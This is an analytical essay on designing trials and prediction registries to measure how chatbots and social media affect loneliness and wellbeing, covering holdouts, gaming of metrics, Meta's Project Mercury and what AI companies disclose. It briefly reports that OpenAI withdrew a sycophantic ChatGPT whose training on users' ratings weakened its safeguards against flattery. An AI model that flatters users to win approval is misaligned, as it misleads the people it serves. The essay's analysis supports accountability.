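Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains that when a company updates its product during a study, the result can be read as an average of the effects of the different versions, weighted by how common each was among the people studied. If half of them used a version that raises loneliness by 0.10 SD and half used a harmless one, the study will find an average increase of 0.05 SD, which is not the effect of either version.

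A company can keep one version of the product fixed for the people in the study, as the guidelines for randomised trials recommend. This works for a study of a few weeks, but over a year participants would end up with an outdated chatbot that nobody else uses, and many would leave.

For long studies, it is better to predict the effect of a feature than of a particular version, as Facebook's holdout does with adverts. OpenAI would predict the effect of whatever memory system ChatGPT has that year. This is also the effect that matters to users, who experience the whole series of updates. To learn whether a particular update made things worse, OpenAI could start a holdout of new users at each major release and compare the early results. But if a harm takes two years to appear and each version lasts six months, no design can attribute the harm to one version with much confidence.

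People in the holdout may also turn to a rival product. If half of them take up another chatbot with a similar memory feature, a true effect of 0.05 SD will look like 0.025 SD, and the company will need four times as many people to detect it. Withholding one feature gives people less reason to leave than withholding the whole product. The company should ask both groups which other AI products they use. If many people in the holdout have switched, a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the company's product has about the same effect as its rivals.

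Attrition depends partly on how hard researchers work to keep participants. *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026), by the polling organisation SMRC, describes a trial in Indonesia in which people were asked to give up social media for a month. SMRC recruited 1,502 people at their homes and gave them 20 per cent of their payment at the start and the rest at the end. It also telephoned them, and visited those it couldn't reach. Only 6.3 per cent dropped out. An AI company couldn't visit everyone, but it could choose a few hundred dropouts at random and spend heavily on reaching them, to learn whether the people who left differ from those who stayed.

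People in Facebook's holdout experiment did not know which group they were in, which removed one source of bias from their self-reported answers. It is harder to keep users from knowing their group when testing a chatbot's memory, because they will notice if it forgets them. The company can at least avoid mentioning memory in the loneliness survey. It should also include some measures that do not rely on self-reports, such as a writing test or, with permission, the number of calls people make.

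### Predicting a slow outcome from quick measures

Companies that release a new model every few months will not want to wait a year for each result. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a partial solution, the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome.

A chatbot company, for example, would first use data from an earlier group of users, followed for a year, to estimate how behaviour in the first month predicted loneliness at the end. Suppose that one fewer evening a week with friends in the first month was associated with 0.10 SD more loneliness after a year. The company would then test a new feature in a one-month experiment. If the feature reduced evenings with friends by 0.2 a week, the predicted increase in loneliness after a year would be 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02 SD. A real index would combine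 many such measures.

Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. With a year and a half of employment data, they could estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

The method assumes that the quick measures capture every route by which the feature affects the outcome, and that the link between those measures and the outcome is the same for the new feature as in the older data. If memory also leads people to confide less in their partners, and nobody measured that, the index won't reflect that harm. A similar problem arose with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which improved blood sugar but raised concerns about the heart.

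*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a similar model at Google, which used quick measures of advert quality, such as relevance, to predict how users' behaviour would change over months. The model worked for many changes to the adverts, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Google had few studies to build the model from, because each had taken about three months. An AI company building a model of loneliness would have the same difficulty, and each data point might take a year.

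Time spent on a product is a tempting quick measure, but a poor one. In the Facebook study, people who saw adverts spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those who didn't, yet valued it about as much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that engagement does not establish long-term value, and suggests outside surveys of whether users regret their time on a platform. A company could reasonably use a surrogate index for most updates if it kept a few year-long holdouts running to check the predictions, but it should report the index as a prediction, not as the measured outcome.

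### What happens when everyone has the product?

Suppose using a chatbot makes a person 0.02 SD lonelier, and having all her friends use one makes her another 0.10 SD lonelier because they call her less often. Someone in the holdout group has no chatbot, but her friends still do, so she is 0.10 SD lonelier than she would be if nobody used one. Everyone outside the holdout is 0.12 SD lonelier. The holdout study will find only the 0.02 SD difference between the two groups.

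Felton, writing about the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012, calls the effect of changing one person's social media use local and the effect of changing everyone's use global. Some researchers doubt that social media is the main cause of the decline, because trials find that people who quit feel only slightly better. Felton replies that these trials study adults or teenagers who stop for a few weeks after years of use, while their friends carry on. The disputed claim is about teenagers who start using social media and keep using it for years, as does everyone they know.

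A teenager who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones, pick up their anxieties, or miss the plans they make online. News organisations and other institutions will also have adapted to social media whether or not she uses it. Felton's argument is a convincing criticism of the trials and removes some evidence against the claim, but it doesn't show that the global effect is large. He does not endorse the claim as a whole.

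The global effect can also be smaller than the local one, or the opposite of it. For example, an office worker without AI may feel worse because she falls behind colleagues who have it. Comparing her with them would make AI look good for well-being, even though she would not be behind if nobody in the office had AI.

To measure a global effect, researchers need to change the behaviour of whole groups. The Indonesian trial made a start by asking 399 people to quit social media on their own and 701 to quit with the willing adults in their households. Overall well-being rose, relative to a control group, by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale among those who quit on their own and by 1.6 among those who quit with their households. Only the household result was statistically significant.

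This does not establish that quitting together works better, because the household group was larger, which made it easier to reach statistical significance, and depression scores improved more among people who quit alone. Felton treats what appears to be the same trial as suggestive evidence, and notes that only about 33 per cent of the other household members complied.

A larger test was due to begin in British schools in autumn 2026. It would involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford (University of Cambridge, *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*). Researchers would randomly choose half the year groups, and an app would limit those pupils to about an hour of social media a day and block it at night. The restrictions would last six weeks (Yorkshire & Humber ARC, *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*). The trial's public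 registration lists self-reported anxiety as the main outcome (ISRCTN, *The IRL Trial*).

Such trials need more people because pupils in the same year group resemble each other, so each adds less information than an unrelated person would. If each year group has about 133 pupils and 2 per cent of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups (an invented figure), the effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + 132 × 0.02, or 3.64. The 4,000 pupils in 30 year groups then provide as much information as about 1,100 unrelated people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.17 SD.

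National laws change behaviour on a larger scale. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) announces a study that will use two decades of data to look for the restrictions' effects. Felton expects such studies to be more credible about short-term effects than long-term ones, because other things also change over several years. He also recommends interviews and surveys to find out how often people feel excluded or see content through their friends.

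AI companies could help by releasing some features one town or school at a time, in random order. The comparison would be imperfect because people talk to others outside their own town, but it would capture more of the global effect than a holdout of scattered individuals. The full effect of products that almost everyone already uses may no longer be measurable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think researchers should in any case study particular design choices, because removing social media from a whole population is not realistic.

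### Is it acceptable to experiment on users?

In January 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. It hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations.

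When Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the experiment in 2014, many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without asking them. Facebook treated users' agreement to its terms of use as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal that published it, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, then issued a statement of concern that users may not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

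Some ethicists thought the outrage was misplaced. Companies change their products for everyone all the time, without consent and without measuring the effects, and few people complain. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy being applied to everyone. If a feature might make people lonelier, giving it to all users without a comparison group exposes more people to that risk, and the company learns less.

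This is a good argument for holdouts, but it does not excuse everything Facebook did. Delaying a feature of unknown value is different from deliberately showing people a gloomier feed. A company should not withhold something it already believes protects users, such as a better response to suicidal messages. It should also set a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse, and have an independent ethics committee review the plan. Such a committee approved the Bradford trial in May 2026.

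A company can get consent without spoiling the comparison by asking new users whether they will take part in studies that delay some features, then randomly assigning only those who agree. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the result will apply less well to users as a whole, but the groups with and without the delay will still be comparable. For children, the company would need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement.

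Privacy is a harder problem because the most informative study would link what people tell a chatbot to how lonely or depressed they are, and the company could use that information to sell them things or keep them talking. An independent organisation should therefore hold the survey answers, and the company should send it only each person's coded identifier, assigned group and totals such as minutes of use. Most questions about long-term effects can be answered without reading the conversations. About three-quarters of the people in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey agreed to share usage records of this kind.

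## How could a company game its own predictions?

A chatbot company could register 21 predictions of which only one matters. It might predict that a year of use will not change twenty things a chatbot hardly affects, such as users' typing speed or how often they visit the dentist, and that loneliness will stay within 0.05 SD of the holdout. A year later, the twenty outcomes have not changed, but loneliness has risen by 0.12 SD. The company announces "20 of 21 predictions confirmed".

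The announcement is true. But if loneliness follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.12 SD puts about 6.4 per cent of users above the level that only the loneliest 5 per cent used to exceed. Among 100 million users, that is 1.4 million more people. A competitor that registered five difficult predictions and got four right would score 80 per cent and look worse.

Averaging the Brier scores would hide the failed loneliness prediction. If the company gave each harmless prediction a 99 per cent probability and the loneliness prediction 90 per cent, its score on loneliness alone would be 0.81, but its average score would be about 0.04, far better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50 per cent.

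The harmless outcomes can also make the harm look less certain. Researchers who test many outcomes often use a stricter significance threshold for each, and the simplest correction divides the usual 0.05 by the number of tests. With 21 outcomes, the threshold falls to 0.0024. A rise in loneliness with a p-value of 0.01 would be significant if it were the only outcome tested, but the company could report that it found no significant harm after correcting for multiple tests.

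The best defence is for an outside body to choose a core set of outcomes that every chatbot company must measure. The set might include loneliness, depression, dependence and the ability to do a task unaided. The registry would show each result separately, without a total, and companies could not use their optional outcomes to justify a stricter statistical threshold for the required ones. Rheumatologists agreed on a core set for trials of arthritis drugs in the early 1990s, which made the trials easier to compare. But a fixed list will miss harms that nobody has thought of, and companies will know which results they need to make look good.

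The table lists the main tactics in the order in which a company could use them.

| Stage | Tactic | Best countermeasure | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Vague wording | The registry rejects predictions without a population, measure, size and date | Somebody has to read every submission |
| | Safe predictions | A required core set of outcomes | New kinds of harm will not be on the list |
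| | A measure that hardly moves | Evidence that the measure has picked up similar changes before | Few measures have such evidence for AI users |
| | A short horizon | A minimum of 12 months, with a later follow-up | The product may be very different by then |
| | A generous margin | One margin for all companies, set by outsiders | People disagree about how much harm is acceptable |
| Measuring | Too few people | A minimum sample size | Small companies have to pool their users |
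| | A comparison group already exposed | A holdout of new users, kept across versions | Some people go without a useful feature for years |
| | Dropping those who quit | Outsiders analyse everyone who started | Tracing leavers is expensive |
| Reporting | Silence | Automatic publication by the registry | It covers only the studies that companies start |
| | Delay | A fixed date, with whatever data exist by then | Some early results will contain errors |
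| | A new version declared a new product | Predictions about a feature, and a survey whenever it changes | An early survey may miss a slow harm |
| | One good result among many | The registry shows every prediction beside its result | The company still writes its own press release |

### Predictions that are hard to fail

A company can game its predictions by forecasting too much harm as well as too little. If it forecasts a rise in loneliness of 0.20 SD and finds 0.12, it can announce that the product was safer than expected. The verdict on the product should therefore depend on whether the result is within the margin, and the forecast should count only towards the company's record as a forecaster.

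A poor questionnaire can hide an effect even if the analysis is honest. Random errors in people's answers increase the spread of scores, so the same difference looks smaller in SD. The measured effect is roughly the true effect multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose memory raises loneliness by 0.07 SD. If the company replaces a good twenty-question scale with a single question whose reliability is 0.5, the effect will appear as 0.049 SD, just inside the margin.

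Barnett and Thiergart discuss a similar problem in tests of dangerous abilities. Failure on a practice task is reassuring only if a model that fails it could not succeed at the real task some other way. They argue that unless developers can justify this assumption, the result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself. Similarly, a company predicting effects on loneliness would have to show that its chosen scale had already detected changes of about the size that matters. This would be difficult, since almost no one has tracked chatbot users for a year on any scale.

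A company could game its prediction by choosing a short horizon, even if its scale measured loneliness perfectly. Suppose loneliness rose along the same kind of curve as people's habit of ignoring Google's adverts, with a final effect of 0.12 SD and a time constant (τ) of 12 months. It would rise by only 0.03 SD after three months, but by 0.08 SD after twelve, enough for the prediction to fail.

### Comparisons that hide the harm

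Under the equivalence rule, a company cannot use a tiny study to confirm that its product is safe. But it may be content with an unclear result. It can report that it found no significant difference, promise more research and do the same next year. A minimum sample size prevents this if the registry enforces it before the study begins.

Choosing the wrong comparison group is harder to spot. A company might compare each new version of a chatbot only with the last one. Suppose each of five successive versions leaves users 0.04 SD lonelier than the one before. Every version passes a margin of 0.05 SD, yet users of the fifth are 0.20 SD lonelier than they would have been without the feature. Medical statisticians call the same problem in drug trials "biocreep". A company can avoid it by keeping one holdout group without the feature through all the versions, although the longer the holdout lasts,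 the more of its members will leave or turn to rival products.

A company can halve the measured effect of a product by leaving out people who quit. Suppose a product makes 1,000 of its 10,000 users lonelier by one standard deviation (SD) and doesn't affect the rest. The average rise is 0.10 SD. If 500 of those 1,000 then leave, the average rise among the remaining 9,500 users is about 0.05 SD. Outside analysts would notice the missing people only if they had a list of everyone who started, so the company should give them a coded list on the first day, before it knows who will leave.

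### Project Mercury

In late 2019, researchers at Meta designed a study in which randomly chosen people would stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. They worked with the survey company Nielsen and called the study Project Mercury. A detailed account appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. It quotes Meta's internal documents at length, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations.

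According to the brief, people in the pilot tests who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta then halted the project, saying bad press about the company had biased the answers. Nick Clegg, then its head of public affairs, asked whether bad press could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried about what would happen "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and mentioned tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the harm cigarettes cause.

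Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputes this account. In remarks quoted by LegalReader, he said the company had designed the study to overcome people's expectations and had begun with a pilot to test the design. He said the study stopped because the design did not work.

Stone's objection is scientifically reasonable, and it also applies to the trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT. But nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company would have stopped the project for the same reason if people had felt worse without Facebook. If the researchers had registered in advance how they would judge the pilot, the decision to stop the project would be much less open to dispute.

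Meta has shared at least one such result. Eight of its researchers were among the 27 people who wrote the large study in which Facebook and Instagram users gave up their accounts for several weeks, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that considers the effects too small to be shocking. The academics had registered a plan for the study, and Meta had no right to block publication. The experiment ran before the US election of November 2020, but the working paper did not come out until April 2025.

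The school districts also accuse Meta of publishing figures that understated problems. In 2018, its researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and found mild "problematic use" in 55 per cent and severe problematic use in 3.1 per cent. Meta published 3.1 per cent as an upper bound for problematic use, but the rate of severe cases can't be an upper bound for all cases, even if the 55 per cent may reflect a very loose definition.

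Another of the districts' comparisons is less convincing. Meta publicly put the upper limit for content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm at 0.05 per cent, whereas 6.7 per cent of people in an internal survey had come across suicide or self-harm on its platform in the past week. Both figures could be right. If 0.05 per cent of the posts that people see break the rules, someone who sees 139 random posts in a week has a 6.7 per cent chance (1 − 0.9995¹³⁹) of seeing at least one that does. A registered prediction therefore has to specify whether it counts posts or people, because a company that can choose afterwards will prefer the smaller number.

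A company can delay a result without suppressing it. A former Meta researcher told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that compulsory legal reviews greatly lengthened research on anyone under 18. The researcher needed special permission to study children under 13, even though the research was meant to support lowering the minimum age for Meta's virtual-reality headsets from 13 to 10. Some review is proper when the participants are children, so a registry should allow time for it and then hold the company to the deadline.

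Automatic publication would have dealt with some of this. An outside organisation would collect the survey answers, and the registry would publish the results on the agreed date. The company could comment on the results but not block them. The rule would also cover pilots, because companies could otherwise avoid publishing unfavourable results by calling those studies pilots. But automatic publication doesn't help if the research never starts. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes recently unredacted documents in which Meta rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health.

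### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on why Meta stopped Project Mercury. The closest ruling concerns a separate claim by 29 states that Meta misled the public about the safety of its platforms. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide that claim in Meta's favour without a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites internal documents in which employees described users as addicted, and holds that a jury could reasonably find Meta's public denials untrue. It does not decide whether Meta lied.

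The trial ended in a settlement that left the question unanswered. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the case before her.

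The school districts' claims have not produced a federal verdict either, but in February 2026 the court refused to dismiss a Kentucky district's case, which resembles more than 1,000 others (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools*, 2026). Meta and its co-defendants settled the first of these cases in May, and the next, brought by a Tucson district, is due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the companies.

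State courts have gone further. A jury in Los Angeles found Meta to blame for social media addiction, and Meta appealed the verdict in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August a New Mexico court ordered it to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026)). At the end of October Meta settled mid-trial with a teenager who blamed its platforms for her mental health problems (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

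The disputes over documents may matter more for registration than the money. The highest court in Washington, D.C., left in place orders that Meta disclose communications about its research on young users, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. The public learned of the Project Mercury allegations from an unredacted court filing, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) covered five years after the pilot. With an entry in a public registry, outsiders would have known in 2020 that a study existed and when to expect its results.

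### Hospitals that avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues studied the effects, using records of older patients from across the United States. They found that hospitals in the two states had shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and that severely ill patients had worse outcomes as a result.

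*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically why publishing an average encourages gaming. In an invented example, 100 fairly healthy patients each have a 99 per cent chance of surviving with surgery and 98 per cent without it. Another 100 are very ill, with an 80 per cent chance with surgery and 50 per cent without. A hospital that operates only on the healthy group has a death rate of 1 per cent and saves one life. If it operates on everybody, it saves 31 lives, but its death rate rises to 10.5 per cent.

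New York adjusted its figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice frailty that the state's records do not capture and turn the patient away. There is also evidence in favour of the report cards. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among New York's older patients had fallen by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, against 19 per cent nationally. They found no sign that more patients had to leave the state for surgery. Hospitals may well have both improved their surgery and avoided some of the sickest patients, and either change would lower the death rate among people who had the operation.

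Wang and colleagues propose two changes to the measure. The first subtracts the outcome that each patient would probably have had without treatment. A hospital could still get the best average by treating only the very ill, who gain the most, and turning away healthier people who would gain a little. The second change therefore rewards the total benefit instead of the average. Even with both changes, the measure works fully only if the regulator knows as much about the patients as the hospital does.

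A chatbot company could improve its users' average loneliness in a similar way, by advertising to sociable people and making the product less attractive to lonely ones. A random holdout removes most of this advantage because it compares users with an untreated group. The company could still dilute the average effect by adding people who barely use the product. Suppose a feature makes one million heavy users 0.50 SD lonelier and doesn't affect nine million light users, so the average increase is 0.05 SD. If the company then puts the chatbot on the phones of 90 million more people who barely use it, the average increase falls to 0.005 SD, even though the original million are still just as lonely. The registry should therefore show the estimated number of people harmed as well as the average.

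### When the questionnaire becomes the target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital judged by its survival rate can raise that rate by turning away sick patients. A company with a chatbot can also change the product until the answers it is measured on improve.

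One item on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is how often people feel that there is somebody they can talk to. Users might start to count the chatbot as somebody, which could improve their scores even if they haven't made new friends or contacted existing ones. If half of all users improved by one point on this item, the average total would improve by half a point. With an SD of 10 points, that is 0.05 SD, the entire margin in the invented registration.

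A company can game its predictions without anyone intending to. Its engineers may try hundreds of small changes and keep those with the best scores, and some will score well because of a quirk in the questionnaire. Something similar contributed to the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and OpenAI said afterwards that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened its existing safeguards against flattery.

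The harm can also move to something that nobody is measuring. A chatbot might reduce loneliness by keeping people company until three in the morning, and they would lose sleep. If the regulator adds sleep to the core set, the company may shorten the late conversations and make the daytime ones harder to leave. Each addition also makes the survey longer, so more people will give up before the end.

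One defence is to keep part of the test secret. Before release, an outside body could pick a few extra outcomes at random from a long list and deposit them, sealed, with the registry. The registry would publish the date of the deposit but keep the contents secret until the survey was over. The company could not tune its product to questions it had not seen. It also could not register predictions about them, so this part would test the product but could not test how well the company predicts. The secret questions would have to change each time, which would make it harder to compare results from year to year.

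Privacy already requires withholding individual survey answers from the company, which would also stop its engineers from training a model on them. This would only slow the tuning, because the UCLA questions are public and any company can ask its own users to answer them.

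## What do AI companies publish, and what must they?

No AI company appears to have publicly registered a prediction of how using its product for months or years will change people. OpenAI and Google have registered plans for experiments lasting four weeks or less, and OpenAI is helping to run a longer trial in Estonian schools. Most of what companies publish about their users is counts of worrying conversations, usage figures, and scores for the chatbot's replies.

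### Counting users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the first group at 560,000 people. The other two come to about 1.2 million each.

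These measurements were made after the fact and don't show how ChatGPT affects people. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a typical year, so many users would mention such thoughts even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

The estimates are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI explains that its detector has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users show signs of psychosis, and the detector catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07 per cent of users. If a revised detector wrongly flags 0.06 per cent, the estimate will rise to about 0.10 per cent although nobody's condition has changed. The company warned that its later figures might not be comparable for this kind of reason. If it registered a prediction about those figures, it would have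 to keep using one version of the detector or run the old and new versions on the same conversations.

OpenAI does not appear to have published new estimates since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives none, though it mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then. If 0.15 per cent of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be more than 1.35 million people a week, but outsiders can't tell whether the share had changed.

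A company that publishes such numbers can also make its product look more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025, six concerned individual people and three combined many cases. One of those three drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. Much of the apparent increase therefore probably reflects what organisations chose to disclose.

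OpenAI's announcement also reported that, in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders judged 97 per cent of the updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard tests of future models. The company published *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) with the update. Readers of a system card can thus learn how a model answers someone who prefers it to real people.

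The test score doesn't measure whether an answer helps the user. A chatbot may encourage a user to call a friend, and the user may ignore it. OpenAI could have connected the score to a change in users by registering a prediction that the better replies would reduce the share of emotionally attached users from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent within six months.

### What OpenAI reports about teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as under 18. OpenAI's first progress report on it, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, followed in October. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

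Two per cent would still be a million people if 50 million teenagers used ChatGPT (an invented number). The figures also measure only the amount of use, so a teenager who spends ten minutes a day asking the chatbot whether her friends really like her counts as a light user.

OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. The company presented this as a sign that its measures work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. But some of those conversations would have ended anyway. If half of all conversations that reach that length normally end within the next five minutes, the reminder has no effect. OpenAI could test this by delaying the reminder by ten minutes in a random sample of conversations.

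On the same day, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's online safety, published tests of the teenage version's alerts to parents. It held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen test accounts, and found that the alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably finished before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a prompt alert. If OpenAI had published a prediction that, say, 95 per cent of alerts would reach parents within an hour of a serious conversation, the two sides would at least have had a standard for judging the results.

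### A longer trial in Estonia

The work most similar to the proposal is about learning. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes measures for following the same students over time. Some are automatic ratings of students' conversations with the chatbot, for instance of whether they persist with a difficult problem. Others are established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, which students take before, during and after a period of access to the chatbot. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI of how a learning app affects Estonian students, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The measures are being studied with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

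This trial has most of what the earlier evidence lacked, including teenage participants, a randomized comparison and partners outside the company. But OpenAI's announcement includes no forecast, no limit on how much loss of skill would be acceptable, and no plan for responding to a bad result. The universities may have registered a plan of their own.

OpenAI was partly responding to the limits of its own earlier trial, which involved more than 300 college students. Some were offered a "study mode", which guides students through a problem instead of simply answering, while the rest used ordinary online resources without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in a microeconomics exam. In neuroscience, the two groups' scores could not be distinguished, and technical problems had cut the time some of the study-mode students spent studying. The company published both results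 and concluded that it needed to know whether any gains last. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes another experiment, which involved more than 1,000 students but only one university assignment.

Results from Estonia have been slow to appear. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported in March that no long-term results had been published, and ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* later reported that researchers expected initial findings before the end of the year. OpenAI's report on education that November still contained no results on learning, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary.

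Satisfaction was poor among the 182 students who rated the Estonian learning app. They gave it 3.07 out of 5, and its net promoter score (the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who give it a low rating) was −27.5. Teachers were more positive about their own use of AI, and 723 of them estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. OpenAI, itself a supplier, cautioned that accounts opened, hours of use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it advised governments to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

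### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Anthropic has published a study of conversations that might leave people less in control of their own lives. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher than others, so training a model on users' ratings could make the problem worse.

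Anthropic's figure of one in 1,300, or about 0.08 per cent, isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania. The companies looked for different things, and Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users over a week. If someone has ten conversations a week and the risk is the same in each, the chance that at least one has severe potential is about 0.8 per cent.

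Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their potential for harm but did not follow the users to see whether harm occurred. In a sample with user feedback, conversations with this potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why. Anthropic could now register a forecast of how common they will be in the coming year, with very little work because the method already exists.

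An earlier Anthropic study, from June 2025, found that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice on personal matters or companionship. People's messages became slightly more positive during these conversations, though the company acknowledged that this did not establish any lasting benefit. Its regular Economic Index reports describe which tasks people and businesses use Claude for, and its system cards include tests for flattery and for replies that encourage delusions. None of these follows the same people for months.

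Google's published work includes the five-day trial of personalised advice by Akbulut and colleagues, and several of its employees helped write the list of ten long-term effects of chatbots. Google also tests whether its most capable models could manipulate people on a large scale. Meta took part in the large study of people who gave up Facebook or Instagram, but it does not appear to have published anything comparable about its chatbot, Meta AI.

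Character.AI missed an unusually good opportunity to study its product's effects on teenagers when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It could have surveyed them beforehand and again six months later, asking how they were sleeping and whether they saw more of their friends or had moved to another chatbot. It doesn't appear to have published such a study. The best evidence on its adult users over a year comes from the outside survey by Zhang and colleagues.

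The table sorts the main publications. The row for predictions is empty.

| Kind of publication | Examples | Comparison group | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term prediction | None found | – | – |
| Measurement after the fact | OpenAI's estimates of users in distress | No | A typical week |
| | OpenAI's figures on teenagers | No | About two months after launch |
| One-off study | OpenAI and MIT's trial of ChatGPT | Yes, among users | 4 weeks |
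| | Google's trial of personalised advice | Yes, among users | 5 days |
| | Anthropic's study of disempowerment | No | Single conversations, with a trend over a year |
| | The Estonian trial (unfinished) | Yes | Several months |
| Test of the model's replies | Well-being tests in system cards | Earlier models | None |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring companies to track a product after release. The provider of a "high-risk" system must write a monitoring plan, then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some educational uses, such as grading students. A general chatbot or an AI companion normally falls outside the category, even if it makes people lonely.

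The article would not produce a registered prediction even for a high-risk system. The monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the public cannot. It does not have to include a forecast or a comparison group.

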